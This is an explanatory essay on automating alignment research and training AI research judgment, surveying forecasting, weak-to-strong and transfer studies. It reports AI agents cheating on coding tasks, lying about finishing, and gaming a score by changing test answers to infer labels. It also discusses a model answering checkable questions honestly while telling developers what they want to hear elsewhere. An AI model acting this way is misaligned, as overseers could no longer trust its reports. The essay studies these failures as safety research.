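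Clymer used "slop" to mean AI research that repeats people's bad opinions, but a commenter said critics use it to mean work with subtle flaws that is hard to distinguish from good work. In the commenter's experience with mathematics and unusual algorithms, correcting a language model's mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer replied that training would teach agents to find such flaws to the extent that people identify them.

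Suppose 20 of 100 draft papers contain an obvious error and five others contain a subtle one, and graders catch 90 percent of the obvious errors but only 20 percent of the subtle ones. They will approve two papers with an obvious error and four with a subtle one. The number of flawed papers falls from 25 to six, but the share of those with subtle errors rises from a fifth to two-thirds. Training agents to win approval would also shift their errors toward subtle ones.

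### Mistakes that surface too late

In most sciences, later evidence corrects mistaken beliefs. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research can't rely on this process. In the paper's account, alignment research aims to estimate the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

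Their argument does not assume that the AI agents doing the research are scheming. Some of the work has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgment of it is systematically flawed, so human approval does not show that it is correct. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

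Combining evidence is another task that is hard to supervise. Suppose we start with even odds that a system is safe, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9 percent chance. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance would be 67 percent. A model trained to predict one experiment at a time gets no practice at combining results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on predictions about correlated events.

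Bowkis and colleagues also consider training on outcomes as a possible solution. Developers who want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. It might learn what makes models behave honestly, but if the tests measure honesty badly, it will learn to predict bad measurements. Developers also can't check whether the skill transfers to designing experiments unless they can already recognize a good experiment. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to address this problem. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict when a skill will transfer, or they could find better ways to evaluate the hard task, such as dividing it into parts that are easier to judge.

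The argument about late errors is stronger for some failures than for others. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. Developers found these problems without a disaster, and a forecaster could be scored on predicting them. Failures that appear only when a model is able to do serious harm are harder, and a good record of predicting ordinary misbehavior may not carry over to them.

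### Alignment research that does have results

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a partial answer to this problem. He is optimistic about research with empirical feedback because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and debating.

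Carlsmith expects automated experiments to also help with the conceptual part of alignment research, because they can improve the methods for evaluating that work. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to learn how it might do on problems too hard for people to grade. A commenter objected that a method might pass on both the easy and the harder problems because its answers look good to the people grading them, then fail on the problems people can't grade.

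Another commenter argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. In the commenter's example, two measurements of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters gave about 1 and 10 milliseconds, and repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. Someone had to realize that one experiment wasn't measuring reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that an experiment can test such an explanation once somebody has proposed it. The commenter answered that we can check an idea an AI supplies, but not its assurance that no important idea is missing. Training on past outcomes has a similar gap, since it can use only the experiments that somebody thought to run.

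Still, a judge that helped only with alignment experiments would be useful. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to training one. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some with subtly bad answers, and measured whether the training had increased any of 16 failures, such as deception or flattery. A forecaster has to predict these increases from the dataset before the training happens. Chen and colleagues trained forecasters on results from the 12 weaker models and tested them on the five strongest, using new datasets. This imitates developers having to predict how a more capable model will behave.

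| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, an open model, before training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, trained on its own successful reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Statistical model using the same four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Two of the signals are a language model's ratings of how coherently and how broadly the dataset encourages misbehavior. The other two are how often the failure appeared in earlier runs and how prone the target model already was to it. When given these signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical model did, so the statistical model's main advantage was better-calibrated probabilities.

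Training on outcomes alone helped much less. The failure increased in about 22 percent of test cases, so a forecaster that always answered 22 percent would have a Brier score of 0.172, only slightly worse than Inkling's 0.165 after training. More data may not help much, because the statistical model stopped improving after about 1,000 examples. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, but they share 32 datasets and so contain much less information than the same number of independent questions would.

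The labels come from multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data, and models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, training raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped, so the benefit did not clearly transfer even between two ways of testing for misbehavior.

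### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Agents can also work on an alignment problem directly if it has a measurable goal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The score is

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher)

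where each term is an accuracy. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had trained on the true labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. One worked for both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. A method they tried with a production-scale model improved its score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed a single test answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label.

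Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that if taste only means picking directions that end up working, it may be enough to try many different directions. That makes sense when each attempt takes hours and receives a score, but without a score nobody can tell which attempt worked. They offer two reasons for optimism. A general solution to this particular problem would help people train models on research that has no score, and the agents' records of failed ideas could supply training data that published papers leave out.

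### Transfer to tasks without an automatic check

Hasan Baig, who led the work on TASTE, expects developers to build benchmarks for taste in easy-to-verify research and train on them, so models should become much better at it. He is uncertain whether this will improve their judgment of hard-to-verify research. He also doubts that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark helps much with others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did. This is only indirect evidence, since such benchmarks are still rare and developers may not have tried very hard.

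Taste transfers between some kinds of research that can be checked. Records of past experiments helped Claude Opus 5 in other training environments, although the judge that Mule and colleagues trained did poorly on newer work from other fields. Tong and colleagues found that training their larger judge on citations also made it about 12 points better at predicting review scores. But citations and review scores both reflect researchers' opinions, so this result is weak evidence that taste would transfer to questions where those opinions are wrong.

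In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary chat. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics with an automatic check, and another on chat requests with rewards from a model trained on human preferences. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an existing model that started from the same base and trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers.

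| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Checked mathematics | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training produced 45 percent of the improvement that chat training did on one chat benchmark and 71 percent on the other. That is considerable transfer, but General-Reasoner's far larger supply of checkable questions added almost nothing. Part of the improvement may just be a base model learning to answer requests properly.

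Outcome training may improve research judgment more than these results suggest. A language model scored the chat answers, and training on human preferences probably helps a model write answers that such a judge scores highly. In research, the goal is to be right, even when people prefer another answer. Yin and colleagues also used small models and did not test research ability.

According to the essay *Research is exploration*, researchers still need to measure how far taste generalizes, or equivalently how quickly it loses value as the frontier moves. This is especially important for alignment, where the systems people most want to understand do not exist yet.

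### Honesty when nobody can check

Even a model with good judgment might not report it honestly. On questions with results, the Brier score encourages honesty. If a model believes that a method will work with probability p but states probability x, its expected score is

expected score = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

which is lowest when x = p. Suppose the model thinks a safety method has a 30 percent chance of working. It can expect a score of 0.21 if it says so and a much worse 0.46 if it says 80 percent. If no result will ever arrive, this score gives it no reason to prefer the honest answer.

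A model that can tell which questions have results could answer those accurately and tell its developers what they want to hear about the rest. Gillen thinks that preventing a model from telling the difference would require severely restricting its knowledge, which might make it useless for many kinds of research. Questions whose results arrive very late partly solve this problem, because perhaps nobody knows when the model makes its prediction which of them will eventually be settled.

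### A test with late answers

Results from after a model's knowledge cut-off could also show whether judgment transfers. Bowkis and colleagues propose training agents on different tasks, then comparing how well they do on completed research from after their cut-offs. They suggest using older, weaker models because more research has finished since those models' cut-offs.

A test of outcome training could start with a model whose training data ends on a known date. Researchers would train one copy on experimental results from before that date. They would train a second copy on the same material with the results shuffled, to check whether any improvement comes from learning the outcomes or just from reading more research. They would train a third on experts' ratings of the same ideas, to see whether outcomes work better than approval.

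All three copies would then predict the answers to questions that people were debating before the cut-off, when no experiment could settle them, and that later evidence settled. Carlsmith notes that some early theoretical ideas about deceptive AI have since become testable, so they could supply some of the questions. Researchers should compile the list from writing of the period before looking up the answers, or they may favor questions whose answers now seem obvious. Predictions recorded at the time could provide a human baseline, since people who already know the answers can't provide a fair one.

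The test would compare the benefit of outcome training on late questions with its benefit on new questions that have quick results:

transfer ratio = gain on late questions / gain on quick questions

Both gains are measured against the copy with shuffled results. If outcome training raises accuracy from 55 to 75 percent on quick questions and from 55 to 60 percent on late ones, the ratio of the late gain to the quick gain is 0.25. Detecting a 5-point gain would take roughly 770 independent questions, and a 10-point gain would take roughly 190. Alignment research may be too young to provide that many, so the test would probably have to include other sciences.

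If outcome training clearly failed to help with questions that took five years to settle, there would be little reason to trust it on questions that may never be settled. Success would be encouraging but weaker evidence, because questions that eventually get an answer may be easier than those that never do, or different in other ways.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the skill carries over. Chen and colleagues trained forecasters on outcomes and tested them on stronger models, but all their questions had quick results. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* used recent alignment papers but did not train the models or include questions that had once been impossible to settle.

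### The risk of speeding up capabilities research

Better research taste would also help people make AI more powerful. *TastyBench* describes automated AI research as one of the fastest paths to superintelligence. Training on outcomes could favor capabilities research, because most of the available results come from training runs, leaderboards and comparisons of methods. A judge trained on them will probably be most useful for similar work.

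The forum post on completing safety papers raises the opposite concern, that AI without taste could speed up capabilities research while safety research falls behind. Capabilities researchers can let agents try huge numbers of ideas and keep whatever improves a score. Safety research has fewer trustworthy scores, and some of its mistakes would be too harmful to risk even once. If so, improving models' taste could help safety research catch up. But TasteVal suggests that taste also greatly reduces the computing needed to improve a score, so capabilities research would benefit too.

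In an online discussion of TASTE, a critic said it sounded like a benchmark for general research taste that Anthropic could train its models to beat. Baig replied that developers would build benchmarks for research that is easy to verify anyway, and that a benchmark of safety research that is hard to verify would help safety more than capabilities. But he conceded that capabilities research also involves judgments that are hard to verify, and that taste may generalize more easily in the future. For now, Baig and colleagues share the benchmark only with AI safety researchers who request it.

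How well research taste transfers therefore affects both the benefit and the risk of training it. If it transfers well, training on capabilities experiments could improve alignment research, but training on alignment research would also speed up capabilities research. If it transfers poorly, alignment researchers will need their own training data, and that data will be less useful for making AI more powerful.
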